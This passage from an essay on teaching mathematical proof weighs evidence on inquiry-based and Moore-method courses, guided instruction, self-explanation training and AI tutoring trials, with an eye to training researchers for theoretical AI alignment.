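The six-point advantage in differential equations is the clearest gain on any test discussed here. It is consistent with earlier research in which, according to the Colorado literature review, inquiry-oriented differential equations courses gave students a deeper understanding of concepts than traditional courses did. But a first course in differential equations usually teaches students to model and analyse change, with few proofs, so the result is weak evidence about proof skill.

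Abstract algebra is closer to the mathematics that theorists use. The overall difference in algebra scores was three points, which was not statistically significant, but the results for men and women differed greatly. In *Inquiry and gender inequity in the undergraduate mathematics classroom*, Johnson, Andrews-Larson and colleagues (2020) analysed the scores of 522 students, using a model that accounts for classmates sharing a teacher. Men in the inquiry-oriented classes scored 7.5 points higher than men in the comparison classes. Women in the inquiry-oriented classes scored 3.9 points lower than women in the comparison classes, although chance could explain that difference.

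The gap between men and women was 14.7 points in the inquiry-oriented classes and 3.3 points in the others. About two thirds of the extra gap came from men scoring higher and one third from women scoring lower. This is roughly the opposite of the Colorado survey, in which IBL raised women's reported gains and the adjusted results showed no significant advantage for men. The two studies used different courses and measures, and many of the IBL classes in the Colorado survey were not inquiry-oriented in the TIMES sense. Still, a class with plenty of student participation won't necessarily help women most.

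Students and teachers were not randomly assigned to these groups. Teachers who join a project like this may be unusually keen, which could have raised scores in both subjects. Keen teachers alone would not explain why only the men in algebra did better, but differences in which students enrolled might.

The algebra test also measured understanding of concepts. Students can often recognise whether a given set is a group, or know what it means for two groups to be isomorphic, but be unable to construct a proof from those ideas. Weber's undergraduates had this difficulty. A higher score shows that a student has more of the knowledge used in proofs, but not whether the student can choose the right piece of it without a prompt.

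### Women's participation and the gap in scores

Since the average gap was so large, the TIMES researchers went on to ask why it varied from class to class. Reinholz and colleagues (2022), in *When Active Learning Is Inequitable*, studied 20 inquiry-oriented classrooms, using classroom videos to count how often women contributed to whole-class discussion. They then fitted a straight line relating those counts to the gap in test scores:

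gap = −0.59 + 0.09 × (contributions per woman)

The gap is the women's average minus the men's, on the researchers' scale, so a negative number means that women scored lower. The line predicts a gap of −0.41 in a class where women made two contributions each, and −0.23 where they made four. The predicted gap reaches zero at about 6.6 contributions each (0.59/0.09), and above that the line predicts that women will outscore men.

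The data can't show that teachers would close the gap by getting each woman to speak seven times. Women may speak more in some classes because they understand the material better. A teacher who explains things well and treats students with respect could also raise both women's scores and their willingness to speak, without either affecting the other. The subject, class size and proportion of women could also affect both.

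Twenty classrooms are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Adjusting for the teacher's experience, the subject, class size and the share of women would mean estimating four more effects from 20 data points. Even the correlation between participation and the gap is uncertain. If it were 0.5, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, or from almost no relationship to a strong one. The gap within each class is also measured imprecisely. In a class of 8 women and 12 men, its standard error is nearly half a standard deviation.

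The count of contributions also leaves out much of what students do. *Hidden competence* (Ernest, Reinholz and Shah, 2019) compared small-group work with whole-class discussion in one inquiry-oriented course. Women made strong mathematical contributions in their groups that did not always carry over into whole-class discussion. Women whose contributions stayed in their groups would count as barely participating in the regression. But if speaking publicly is itself what helps, because the whole class then tests the student's ideas, whole-class contributions are the right thing to count.

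Researchers could settle this fairly directly by asking a randomly chosen half of a large group of teachers to invite contributions in a way that raises women's participation, then seeing whether the gap on the test narrows. In the meantime, the finding is a good reason for anyone running such a class to keep track of who speaks. In the strict Moore method, Moore decided who went to the board and called on the weakest student first. That would spread participation more evenly than waiting for volunteers, but it also put the weakest students under the most pressure.

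### Whether students learn faster

To show that IBL builds proof skill faster, a study would have to record how many hours students need to reach a fixed standard, or give both groups equal hours and compare their scores. The comparisons above do neither. Students were tested at the end of a course, and one course can take far more hours than another.

In the IBL courses that Laursen and colleagues studied, students had work due at nearly every class and spent substantial time on it. They also made heavy use of office hours, where timely help could make the difference between useful struggle and wasted time. IBL students may therefore have worked more hours and received more individual help than lecture students, and either could raise test scores regardless of what happened in class. Instructors named the extra time and effort as the main drawback of teaching this way, and in a small training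 programme, mentors' time may be scarcer than students'.

A modest difference in hours worked could account for the best result in the TIMES data. Suppose, using an invented starting score and invented hours, that both groups would have scored 25 on the differential equations test at the start of the course, and that the inquiry-oriented students worked ten hours a week and the others eight. The inquiry-oriented students then gained 30 points and the others 24, which is a quarter more, but both groups gained three points for every weekly hour of work. Students can therefore score higher at the end of term while learning at the same speed, or more slowly.

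Speed also depends on how much material the course covers. In the IBL courses the Colorado team studied, students' progress through the problems set the pace, rather than a fixed schedule. A student may need a week to find a proof they could read in twenty minutes, so a teacher who waits for students to find each proof will usually get through fewer theorems than one who presents the proofs. Under the rules the MAA survey describes, a theorem the class cannot prove may stay unproved.

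The choice of test can therefore decide whether IBL or lecture students score higher. Suppose a lecture class covers the whole syllabus and its students can answer half the questions on any part of it. An IBL class covers 60% of the syllabus, and its students can answer 70% of the questions on what they covered and none on the rest. On a test of the topics both classes studied, the IBL students score 70% and the lecture students 50%. On a test of the whole syllabus, the IBL students score 42% (0.6 × 70%) and the lecture students still score 50%. The IBL class would have to cover about 71% of the syllabus to match the lecture class.

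Which test is fairer depends on what students need the missing material for. Students who have learned to prove things well may learn the remaining theorems quickly from a book, and the later grades of IBL students in the four-university study show little sign that the gaps in their courses held them back. The missing material matters more when solving a later problem depends on knowing that a piece of mathematics exists, as the work on AI debate depended on a quantity from query complexity.

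Critics of IBL put much more weight on these costs. *Inquiry-based mathematics education* (2022), a review of the movement to reform university mathematics through IBL, concludes that the call for reform "seems unjustified". It objects to the premise that learners should work out unfamiliar mathematics for themselves. The results above are consistent with a milder criticism. IBL students judged proofs about as well as lecture students did, and in one exploratory study their approach to constructing proofs looked more promising. These results might justify a slower course for people who want to do research, but they don't support the claim that IBL is faster.

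## What later grades and course choices show

If IBL gives students more proof skill, they should do better in the next course that needs it. Researchers can use university records to check this, because students from IBL and lecture classes often go on to take the same later courses and exams. Their grades also show whether the slower pace of IBL left harmful gaps. When students can choose their courses, the records show who kept taking mathematics.

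Grades are a rough measure, since in some courses a student can earn a B mainly by calculating. Records also don't remove selection effects, because a keen student who picks an IBL class will probably still be keen the following year.

### How the Colorado evaluators compared transcripts

The four-university study used transcripts as well as surveys and tests. Instructors had argued that grades in IBL and lecture sections of the same course weren't comparable, because the sections emphasised and assessed different things. The study therefore examined the mathematics courses students took in the following two years.

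The evaluators had trouble finding fair comparisons. A second methods appendix, *Study Methods* (Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, 2011), describes how they collected 6,897 records from six courses at three universities, then dropped three of the courses. One had too strong a selection effect. Students took another so late in their degrees that they had few mathematics courses left to take. The third existed only as an IBL course, and the older version the evaluators had hoped to compare it with turned out to use practically the same methods.

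The other three courses had 3,212 students, but the evaluators left 815 first-year students out of the comparison. The results come from the remaining 2,397, of whom 383 had taken IBL.

| | Introduction to proof | Advanced proof course | First-year honours course |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBL students | 211 in 12 sections | 123 in 9 sections | 49 in 2 sections |
| Lecture students | 1,130 in 60 sections | 786 in 42 sections | 98, chosen from 913 in 6 sections |
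| How students entered IBL | Often without knowing; some by word of mouth | Much the same | By invitation, for strong results in mathematics |
| How the evaluators handled selection | Adjusted for earlier grades and number of mathematics courses | The same | Matched two lecture students to each IBL student |

Both proof courses were at one university, where the timetable did not say which sections used IBL. Some students told interviewers that they did not know until the first day of class. Self-selection was therefore modest, but students who took the IBL introduction to proof did have higher earlier grades, despite having taken fewer mathematics courses. The evaluators estimated how later grades depended on earlier grades and the number of mathematics courses taken, then compared the average later grades they would expect if the two groups had been equal on both.

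This adjustment doesn't account for other differences between the sections. IBL sections generally had teaching assistants, paid for by the IBL grant, who helped in class and held office hours. Lecture sections usually had at most a grader who never came to class. The evaluators also included only students who had received a grade, so the IBL results leave out anyone who withdrew from an IBL section. If a larger share of struggling students withdrew from IBL sections than from lecture sections, that alone would make the IBL group look better.

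The first-year course, at another university, needed a different approach. Just over half of the IBL students had scored above 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of their college entrance test, while the largest group of lecture students had scored between 601 and 700. The evaluators gave each student an index,

1075 × (high-school grade average) + 4 × (mathematics score) + 4 × (verbal score),

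and looked for two lecture students in the same 500-point bracket as each IBL student. They also tried to match intended major, year of study, gender and ethnicity.

The index weights mathematics and verbal scores equally, which is a weakness because the department chose students for their mathematics. For example, a student with a high-school average of 3.8 who scores 760 in mathematics and 600 in the verbal test has an index of 9,525, and so does a student with the same average who scores 650 and 710. They would count as a perfect match despite a 110-point difference in mathematics. The honours section is more likely to contain the first student.

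Matching also doesn't show why a lecture student with equally good scores wasn't in the honours section. Perhaps the department didn't invite them, in which case their record in mathematics was probably weaker in some way the index missed. Or perhaps they declined, which suggests less interest in hard mathematics. The two groups' courses were also very different apart from IBL, since the honours sections had about 25 students each and the lectures had several hundred.

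### Later grades and later courses

In all three courses, IBL students' later grades were at least as good as lecture students'. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and both favoured IBL. Instructors often worry that the material an IBL course leaves out will hurt students later. These grades show no such harm, but they don't quite rule it out, because any remaining advantage IBL students had in motivation or ability could hide a small disadvantage from the missing material.

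Students who took the IBL version of either proof course took no more mathematics afterwards than lecture students. They took slightly fewer electives, though chance could explain the difference. But 39% of students in the introduction to proof and 52% of those in the advanced course were seniors, so many had little time left for more courses. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether IBL made students want more mathematics.

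The first-year students had more time, and those from the honours sections did take more IBL courses than their matches. This may be partly because the honours course was the first of a three-term sequence. The next two terms also came in IBL versions, so a student could take more IBL just by staying on the same track.

The number of electives is more informative. Women from the IBL sections later took about one more elective than the women matched with them, a statistically significant difference. But the group was very small: about 38% of the matched sample were women, which would mean roughly 19 in the IBL sections. The evaluators also couldn't find women in the lecture sections with scores as high as some of those 19, so they accepted matches with slightly weaker records, who might have taken fewer electives anyway.

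### Students with low earlier grades

The largest effect appeared among students who had earned low grades before the course. The evaluators split students in the introduction to proof into three groups by their earlier mathematics grades, on the American scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. Among those who had averaged below 2.5, IBL students averaged 2.41 in later required courses and lecture students averaged 1.95. IBL made little difference to the later grades of students with medium or high earlier averages.

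Most students' grades fell by several tenths of a point as they moved from calculation to proof. The exception was the low-achieving IBL students, whose grades rose by about 0.3 points in the next term. Some of them had presumably been unlucky earlier and would have recovered anyway, but the same should have been true of the low-achieving lecture students, whose grades did not improve.

The evaluators think IBL taught these students problem-solving strategies and study habits that stronger students already had. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that struggling students benefited from having a teaching assistant.

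As on the proof test, the number of comparisons matters. With three groups and four kinds of later grade (next term, required, elective and IBL courses), there were 12 comparisons, and two were significant. If IBL had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%, and the chance of two or more would be about 12%. The evaluators also compared men with women, changes in grades, and numbers of courses, so they had more than 12 chances to find a difference.

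Instructors had predicted in interviews that weaker students would benefit most, which makes the result more credible than it would be from those figures alone. Both significant differences were in the low-achieving group. But the evaluators could test the prediction in only one course at one university, because the honours course had no low achievers and students in the advanced course took too few later courses to be divided by achievement. A University of Colorado summary lists the rise in grades among the main findings, but it reports the same data, so it isn't a replication.

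Replication matters less for alignment programmes because they would rarely admit people from the low-achieving group. The students most like the programmes' applicants did about equally well after either kind of course.

### Why earlier grades don't measure motivation

Two students can both have a B average even though one did little work and the other spent every weekend on problem sets. Matching on grades treats them as the same. If students like the second are more likely to choose an IBL class and to keep working when a later course gets hard, IBL will appear to raise later grades even if it teaches nothing extra.

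Suppose that among students with equal earlier grades, the keen ones go on to average 3.2 and the rest 2.6, whichever class they take. If 70% of the IBL class and 40% of the lecture class are keen, the class averages will be

0.7 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 3.02 and 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 2.84.

IBL then seems to raise grades by 0.18 of a point. To produce the 0.46 gap among low achievers in the same way, the share of keen students would have to differ by 77 percentage points. That seems unlikely in a course where some students didn't know they had signed up for IBL. Motivation could easily explain the small overall differences in the Colorado data, but probably not the whole gap among low achievers.

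The teachers of one elective checked their own results for this kind of selection. *Examples and Results from a BSc-level Course on Domain Specific Languages* (2019) describes the elective, which they hoped would prepare students for compulsory courses in signals and control theory. Students who took it were more likely to pass the compulsory courses and got higher grades in them. But they had also done slightly better than their classmates in the three semesters before the elective, and those who passed it had done better still. Counting only students who completed a course therefore adds a second selection effect.

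Adjusting for those earlier semesters would help, but it might not be enough. Hoffman, Williams and Kephart (2024), in *The Use of Guided Reflections in Learning Proof Writing*, followed 36 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, who wrote weekly reflections on their own proofs. The 15 who wrote good reflections later earned clearly higher grades in real analysis than the other 21, though the two groups' grades in the preceding course, linear algebra, had not differed significantly.

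Writing the reflections may have helped. But the ratings depended partly on how many reflections a student handed in, and the higher-rated group completed about 11 on average, compared with about 7 for the others. The ratings may therefore have picked out more diligent students, a difference that linear algebra grades would largely not have shown. The higher-rated group also had somewhat higher linear algebra grades, and with 36 students a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

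### Marty's ten-year comparison

*Getting to Eureka!* (Marty, 1991) found much larger differences. It compared 120 students who took an alternative course in mathematical reasoning at Cleveland State University with 190 who had conventional teaching. Both groups were preparing for a compulsory course in real analysis. Students from the alternative course were two to three times as likely to pass real analysis and four times as likely to continue in advanced mathematics.

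Chance is an unlikely explanation. If 60% of Marty's students and 30% of the others had passed, a gap that large would almost never arise by luck among 310 students. But the ratios also imply that the lecture students did very badly. At most half of them can have passed if Marty's students were twice as likely to pass, and at most a third if Marty's students were three times as likely. A good lecture course might therefore have closed much of the gap.

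The students entering the two courses may not have been comparable either. The MAA survey mentions no adjustment for earlier grades or interest in mathematics, and it describes the sample as students who *completed* the introductory course. Marty designed, taught and evaluated the new course, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of his skill and enthusiasm. Selection would have to be strong to double a pass rate by itself, but combined with an unusually committed teacher and weak lectures, it could account for a large part of the difference.

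Even if the course did cause the improvement, several of its features could have been responsible. Marty drilled students on one technique at a time with basic problems and had them present at the board. Marty also had them use each technique in several areas of mathematics, covered only as much content as they needed to prove something meaningful, and encouraged alternative proofs.

Of these, only the presentations are central to the Moore method. Moore's students worked through one subject in depth and had to work out for themselves how to approach hard theorems, without first practising the technique each one needed. Hoffman and colleagues treat Marty's study as a comparison between courses built around a subject and courses built around proof techniques. Marty similarly concluded that developing students' approach to mathematical content is more effective than concentrating on the content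 itself. If this reading is right, his results are better evidence for teaching techniques directly than for IBL.

There is some independent reason to think that practising in several areas helps. *Does Content Matter in an Introduction-to-Proof Course?* (Savic, 2017) broke 43 correct student proofs into 673 small steps and classified the reason for each. About 35% of the steps in proofs about sets and functions came from applying a definition, compared with about 7% in real analysis. School algebra made up 17% of the real analysis steps but hardly appeared elsewhere. A student who learns to prove things in only one subject may therefore get little practice at the kinds of steps another subject needs. However, the real analysis proofs were nearly all about continuous functions, so other topics in analysis might look different. All 43 proofs came from an inquiry-based course that covered four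 areas of mathematics, so teachers can combine IBL with practice in several areas.

A more recent course at UMBC helps to separate the effect of teaching proof techniques from the effect of the class format. It taught proof techniques across elementary topics, as Marty's did, but spent three quarters of class time on lectures and guided examples, with small-group work in a weekly discussion section. UMBC's *Teaching them to think* (2025) reports that students who had earned a B or C in linear algebra were much more likely to get through real analysis if they had taken this course first. Students with an A were likely to do well either way.

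So a mostly lectured course can also be followed by better results in real analysis. The course was optional, though, and students who skipped it went straight from linear algebra to real analysis. Those who took it had an extra term of practice with proof, which might have helped however it was taught. UMBC has since decided to make the course compulsory, which allows a better test. Comparing all students from before the change with all students from after it would remove the effect of who chose to enrol, although other things may have changed at the same time.

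At Seattle University, students can take an extra class without lectures alongside their introduction to proofs. Students attempt six to eight problems at home, discuss them in groups, and present solutions for the last 45 minutes of class. Yurasovskaya reports in *Low Stakes, High Rewards* that among students who needed extra support, the number earning a B− or better rose by half and the number with non-passing grades fell by half. About half of each proofs class chooses to join, and they get two more hours of class a week and individual feedback on their written proofs.

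The Colorado, UMBC and Seattle results all suggest that students with weaker records gain from these courses, even though one used IBL, one was mostly lectures and one supplemented an ordinary course. All three gave students more help or more supervised practice with proof, which may matter more to struggling students than presenting at the board. A department could test this by teaching Marty's syllabus to two groups for the same number of hours, with student presentations in only one.

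### From persistence in a degree to persistence in research

Much of Marty's fourfold difference in continuing with mathematics may reflect the pass rates rather than greater persistence. If students had to pass real analysis before going further, a group that passed two to three times as often would also continue two to three times as often, even if its members were no more eager. Dividing out the difference in pass rates leaves Marty's students between 1.3 and 2 times as likely to continue once they had passed. Only this remaining difference, which is still substantial, could reflect greater interest or willingness to keep going.

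Calculus workshops at Berkeley, on which Yurasovskaya partly modelled the Seattle class, seem to have improved persistence too. According to a University of Maryland account, students who attended them did well in later courses that had no workshops and were significantly more likely to graduate, especially in mathematics-based fields. These were first-year calculus students, many of them at risk of failing, whereas people who apply to a programme in theoretical alignment have usually finished a degree.

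Better grades don't necessarily lead students to take more mathematics, either. The low achievers in the Colorado study earned higher grades after IBL but took about as many later mathematics courses as low achievers taught by lecture.

Continuing with a degree also takes a different kind of persistence from research. A student who signs up for another course gets a syllabus, deadlines and problems that somebody has already solved. Someone trying to define what it means for an AI system to want something may work for months without knowing whether a good definition exists. Researchers also have to recognise when an approach is hopeless and drop it, whereas students earn credit only for finishing. A student who leaves mathematics for computer science counts as lost in such records, although the theory of AI debate draws heavily on computer science.

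What people do after a doctorate is closer to the outcome that matters, though doctoral admission brings its own selection effects. The most relevant undergraduate result may be a minor one from the Colorado study. High-achieving students who had taken the IBL introduction to proof, and so knew what it was like to have to produce proofs themselves, went on to take more IBL courses than high achievers from the lecture sections.

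The course may have led them to like working this way, or they may have liked it already and heard by word of mouth which section to join. That uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone judging the teaching, but less so for a programme choosing applicants, since someone who has voluntarily taken two or three such courses probably likes working that way, whatever the reason.

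## What controlled experiments say about guidance

Grades and transcripts can't fully separate the effect of a course from the effect of who signed up for it. Experiments do this much better because the researcher decides who gets which teaching, usually at random. But most experiments test how much help a learner should get and when, which is narrower than testing a whole IBL course. The lessons often last only a few hours, and most of the learners are schoolchildren or undergraduates.

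### How help could speed learning or slow it

A proof from one of these experiments illustrates the disagreement. A whole number is *triadic* if it is 3 more than a multiple of 4, like 7 or 11, and *monadic* if it is 1 more, like 5 or 29. The theorem is that there are infinitely many triadic primes.

Suppose there were only finitely many, 3, p₂, …, pₙ, and let

M = 4p₂p₃⋯pₙ + 3.

M is odd, and none of the listed primes divides it, so all its prime factors are monadic. A product of monadic numbers is always monadic, because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. But M is triadic, which is a contradiction, so the list was incomplete.

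A teacher could show students this proof and then set them a similar problem, or give them only the theorem, as Moore would have done.

The argument for showing students the proof is that searching for it can overload *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A student searching for the proof has to keep track of two definitions, the supposedly complete list, the contradiction they are aiming for and the number they are trying. A beginner may have no attention left to notice why one attempt works better than another, and so may learn little even if they find the proof. A worked example removes the search and lets the student concentrate on the method.

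The argument for letting students try first is that a failed attempt can show them what the solution has to achieve. Many would begin with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies all the primes on the list and adds 1. Here that gives 3 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 232 = 2³ × 29, which has no triadic prime factor. A student who has seen this fail can see why M has to be triadic, whereas someone who reads the proof first may accept "4 times the product, plus 3" as a trick.

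Both effects could be real, in which case the best order depends on which is larger for a given learner and topic.

### The case against minimal guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, made the best-known argument for showing students the method. They grouped discovery, problem-based, experiential and inquiry-based teaching together and argued that all of them ignore how memory works. People can handle only a few new items at once, but these limits largely disappear for material already in long-term memory. Chess masters, for example, can remember a position from a real game at a glance because they recognise familiar patterns in it. On this view, learning means adding to long-term memory, and searching for solutions without help is a slow way to do that. They cited experiments in which algebra students learned more from studying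 worked examples than from solving equivalent problems.

Kirschner and colleagues also reject an assumption behind the Moore method, that students learn a subject best by doing what its researchers do. Students don't have the hundreds of proofs that a mathematician can draw on when looking for a new one. Weber's undergraduates knew the relevant facts about groups but could not tell which to use. They arguably needed someone to teach them strategies such as looking for a preserved property.

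In a later summary, *Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, Clark, Kirschner and Sweller argue for "fully guided instruction". They still want students to solve problems independently, but as practice after a teacher has explained the material.

The main reply to Kirschner and colleagues was that few people teach in the way they criticized. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, pointed out that good problem-based and inquiry teaching includes a lot of guidance. Teachers structure the tasks, prompt students to explain themselves and lecture briefly when students need it. This describes the IBL classes in the Colorado study well and the strict Moore method less well, although even Moore guided students by dividing the subject into theorems they had some chance of proving.

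Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) tested this distinction in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* with two meta-analyses, which statistically combine results from many studies. Students learned more from explicit teaching than from unassisted discovery, by 0.38 standard deviations across 580 comparisons. But they learned more from discovery with support, such as feedback or prompts to explain their reasoning, than from other kinds of teaching, by 0.30 standard deviations across 360 comparisons.

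So Kirschner and colleagues were right to criticize unguided learning, but wrong to treat all inquiry teaching as unguided. A Moore-method class falls between Alfieri and colleagues' two groups, because students work without help at home and then get detailed criticism at the board. Neither group's figure can therefore serve as an estimate of the method's effect, and many of the studies behind those figures involved children learning simple material.

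### Trying a problem before the explanation

The learning scientist Manu Kapur designed *productive failure* to combine the benefits of struggle and explanation. Students first attempt a problem that requires an idea they have not been taught, and produce as many partial solutions as they can. A teacher then explains the standard solution by comparing it with theirs.

Researchers pooled 166 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and solving them afterwards. Students who tried the problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of conceptual understanding and of applying ideas to new problems. They did no better or worse at carrying out procedures. Children aged roughly 7 to 11 did slightly better with instruction first, as did people learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment.

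The same analysis gives 0.87 as the true effect after allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. That figure deserves little weight because the method behind it uses only the statistically significant results and tends to overestimate the average when the true effect differs between studies. Also, about half of the 166 comparisons were quasi-experiments, and in many of those the two groups differed in more than the order of teaching.

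Selection effects can also return when students choose whether to do the exercises. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes a university course in which about 60% of students volunteered to work, before key lectures, on problems designed to make them fail. The course's pass rate had historically been 55%, and the volunteers' rate was 20% higher. If that is a relative increase, to 66%, the exercises may have had no effect, because the overall pass rate would still have been 55% if just under 40% of the other students passed.

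The randomised evidence is still good enough to take seriously, and it is unexpectedly relevant to the Moore method. When one student proves a theorem at the board, classmates who tried and failed to prove it at home experience something close to productive failure, because they see a solution after struggling with the problem themselves.

However, the benefit in the experiments was larger when the teaching built on students' own attempts. A classmate who presents a correct proof has no particular reason to discuss the attempts that failed. In the triadic example, the teacher could have someone also put 232 = 2³ × 29 on the board, then ask the class what M does that 232 did not. Students also gained more when they worked on the initial problem in groups, which Moore's rules would have prevented. And if nobody proved the theorem, Moore's students did not get an explanation after their failed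 attempts.

Some experiments also suggest that trying first loses its advantage as learners have to consider more things in relation to one another, and proofs usually require a lot of this. Most of the pooled comparisons involved school or introductory topics, such as how to measure the spread of a set of numbers, so a first attempt at a hard theorem may be less productive than the average suggests.

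### Less help as expertise grows

Kirschner and colleagues accept that guidance stops being an advantage once learners know enough to guide themselves. The best-known evidence comes from *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, 2001), which reports experiments with trade apprentices. The apprentices initially learned more from worked examples, but after more training they learned more from solving problems. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. A likely reason is that people who already understand a method must still reconcile the explanation with what they know, which takes effort and teaches them little.

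*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 experiments on this effect. Learners who knew little about the topic did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more help, while those who knew a lot did about 0.4 better with less.

In these experiments, "expert" usually means someone who already knows the particular topic, sometimes only from a few hours of training, rather than someone with a strong general background. The case for giving people with mathematics degrees very little help is therefore weaker than it may seem. A topologist who has never seen query complexity is a beginner at it, although they will probably stop being one quickly.

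The amount of help should therefore depend on the topic as well as the person, and should fall as the person learns. A teacher might begin a new area with a complete proof, follow it with a proof that has some steps missing, and only then give a theorem with no proof. McLoughlin's line-by-line model proofs work something like the middle stage. A course that gives the same amount of help throughout, whether a lot or a little, is hard to reconcile with these results.

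### Training students to explain proofs to themselves

Few of these experiments involved proofs. The most relevant exceptions tested *self-explanation*, in which a reader stops after each line to work out why it is true and what it is for. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes three experiments with mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University in England.

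The training was short and generic. It told students to explain each line using earlier lines or their own knowledge, and to ask themselves why the author had used each idea. Merely restating the line, or thinking "OK, that makes sense", would not count as an explanation. Students then saw an example and practised on another proof, without feedback. With the triadic primes, a useful question is why the product in M leaves out 3. If it included 3, M would be a multiple of 3, so one of the listed primes would divide it.

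In the first experiment, Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 students to the training or to reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the proof about triadic primes, commented on it line by line and took a test. The questions covered why particular steps followed, how the proof was structured and whether its methods would work elsewhere.

Trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, an effect size of 0.95. The difference remained after adjusting for how long students had studied the proof. For comparison, third-year students outscored first-year students by about three points. Trained students gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 against 5.8).

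A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 other students while they read silently. The training made them look back and forth between lines more often, as professional mathematicians do, and again raised their scores.

These students read alone in a laboratory just after the training, so the third experiment, which took place in a first-year calculus lecture, is a better guide to ordinary teaching. Students with odd identification numbers spent 15 minutes on the training booklet, and those with even numbers spent the same time on a booklet about time management. The trained students did 0.41 standard deviations better on a proof they read immediately afterwards, and 0.35 better on a different proof 20 days later, with no further training.

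The later result is uncertain. The analysis included the 107 students who attended both lectures, which gives a 95% confidence interval around 0.35 of about −0.03 to 0.73. But the advantage across both tests combined was statistically significant, and there was no sign that it had faded much.

This is unusually direct evidence about speed, because both groups spent 15 minutes and one ended up better at reading proofs. But reading is only one part of proof skill, and Hodds and colleagues did not ask anyone to construct a proof. They also didn't find out whether students kept using the technique with textbooks and lecture notes.

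Some evidence suggests that explaining things to oneself also helps with producing arguments. Hodds and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong, Lawson and Keeves in which high-achieving 14- and 15-year-olds used self-explanation to study a theorem about circles. The students later did better than a control group at solving problems, especially ones that required combining several theorems or drawing a new figure. This is closer to finding a proof, but it is still school geometry.

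Adding explanation has been less successful. Roy, Alcock and Inglis compared students who read an ordinary proof with students who spent the same time on an electronic version with highlighted steps and a recorded commentary. Those who got the commentary remembered less. Roy and colleagues suggested that it had removed the need for students to think up explanations themselves. Moore gave students little help for a similar reason, but this study involved reading a finished proof, which his rules largely kept students from doing.

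Self-explanation training would therefore suit a modified Moore method well. It costs almost nothing, since Alcock, Hodds and Inglis provide the booklet in *Self-Explanation Training for Mathematics Students* under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Weber and Savić (2025) review later work in *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving* and note that researchers still don't know which kinds of question help most or why.

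### When the help comes from AI

A student stuck on a proof at home can now ask an AI system for it. Moore enforced his ban on books partly by choosing students who hadn't read any, but a programme today can't assume that participants will struggle alone unless it gives them a reason to. Several recent trials have tested the effects of this kind of help on students.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two AI tutors, or neither, for mathematics practice. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had instructions meant to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers. Compared with students without AI, practice grades were 48% higher for students using the ordinary version and 127% higher for those using the hint-giving version.

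When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. The students with the ordinary version had been using it as a "crutch", often by asking for the answer. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm. Its users had done far better than the students without AI during practice, but they did no better once the AI was gone, so performance with help is a poor measure of learning.

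AI may also affect whether people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. That group solved fewer of the last three problems, and skipped more of them, than people who had worked alone from the start. Since there was no penalty for a wrong answer, the researchers interpret skipping as a lack of persistence. But people could also have skipped problems out of annoyance at suddenly losing the tool, and three fraction problems are a very short test of the persistence that research requires over months.

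In October 2026 a large university trial appeared to show that AI tutoring lowers grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to courses with or without a tutor. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

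We can learn very little about tutoring from these results, because hardly any students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15), which is hard to believe. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer, instead of in the default mode, which gave them the answer.

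The fall in grades could have come from another difference between the sections. With 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could have a noticeable effect. The more useful finding may be that when students were left to themselves, about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. A Moore-method class mostly provides feedback on students' own arguments.

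Students seem to learn more with AI when somebody plans how they will use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams where students could not use AI. In another university trial, encouraging students to use an AI tool made more of them use it but did not improve their grades, while guidance on how to use it raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

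A trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, is evidence against a universal rule that students should work alone before they get help from AI. The researchers had 334 university students prepare for an exam in one of three ways: with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading independently, or with unrestricted access to the tutor. Students with AI learned more than those without it, and those with unrestricted access did about 0.2 standard deviations better than those who had to wait.

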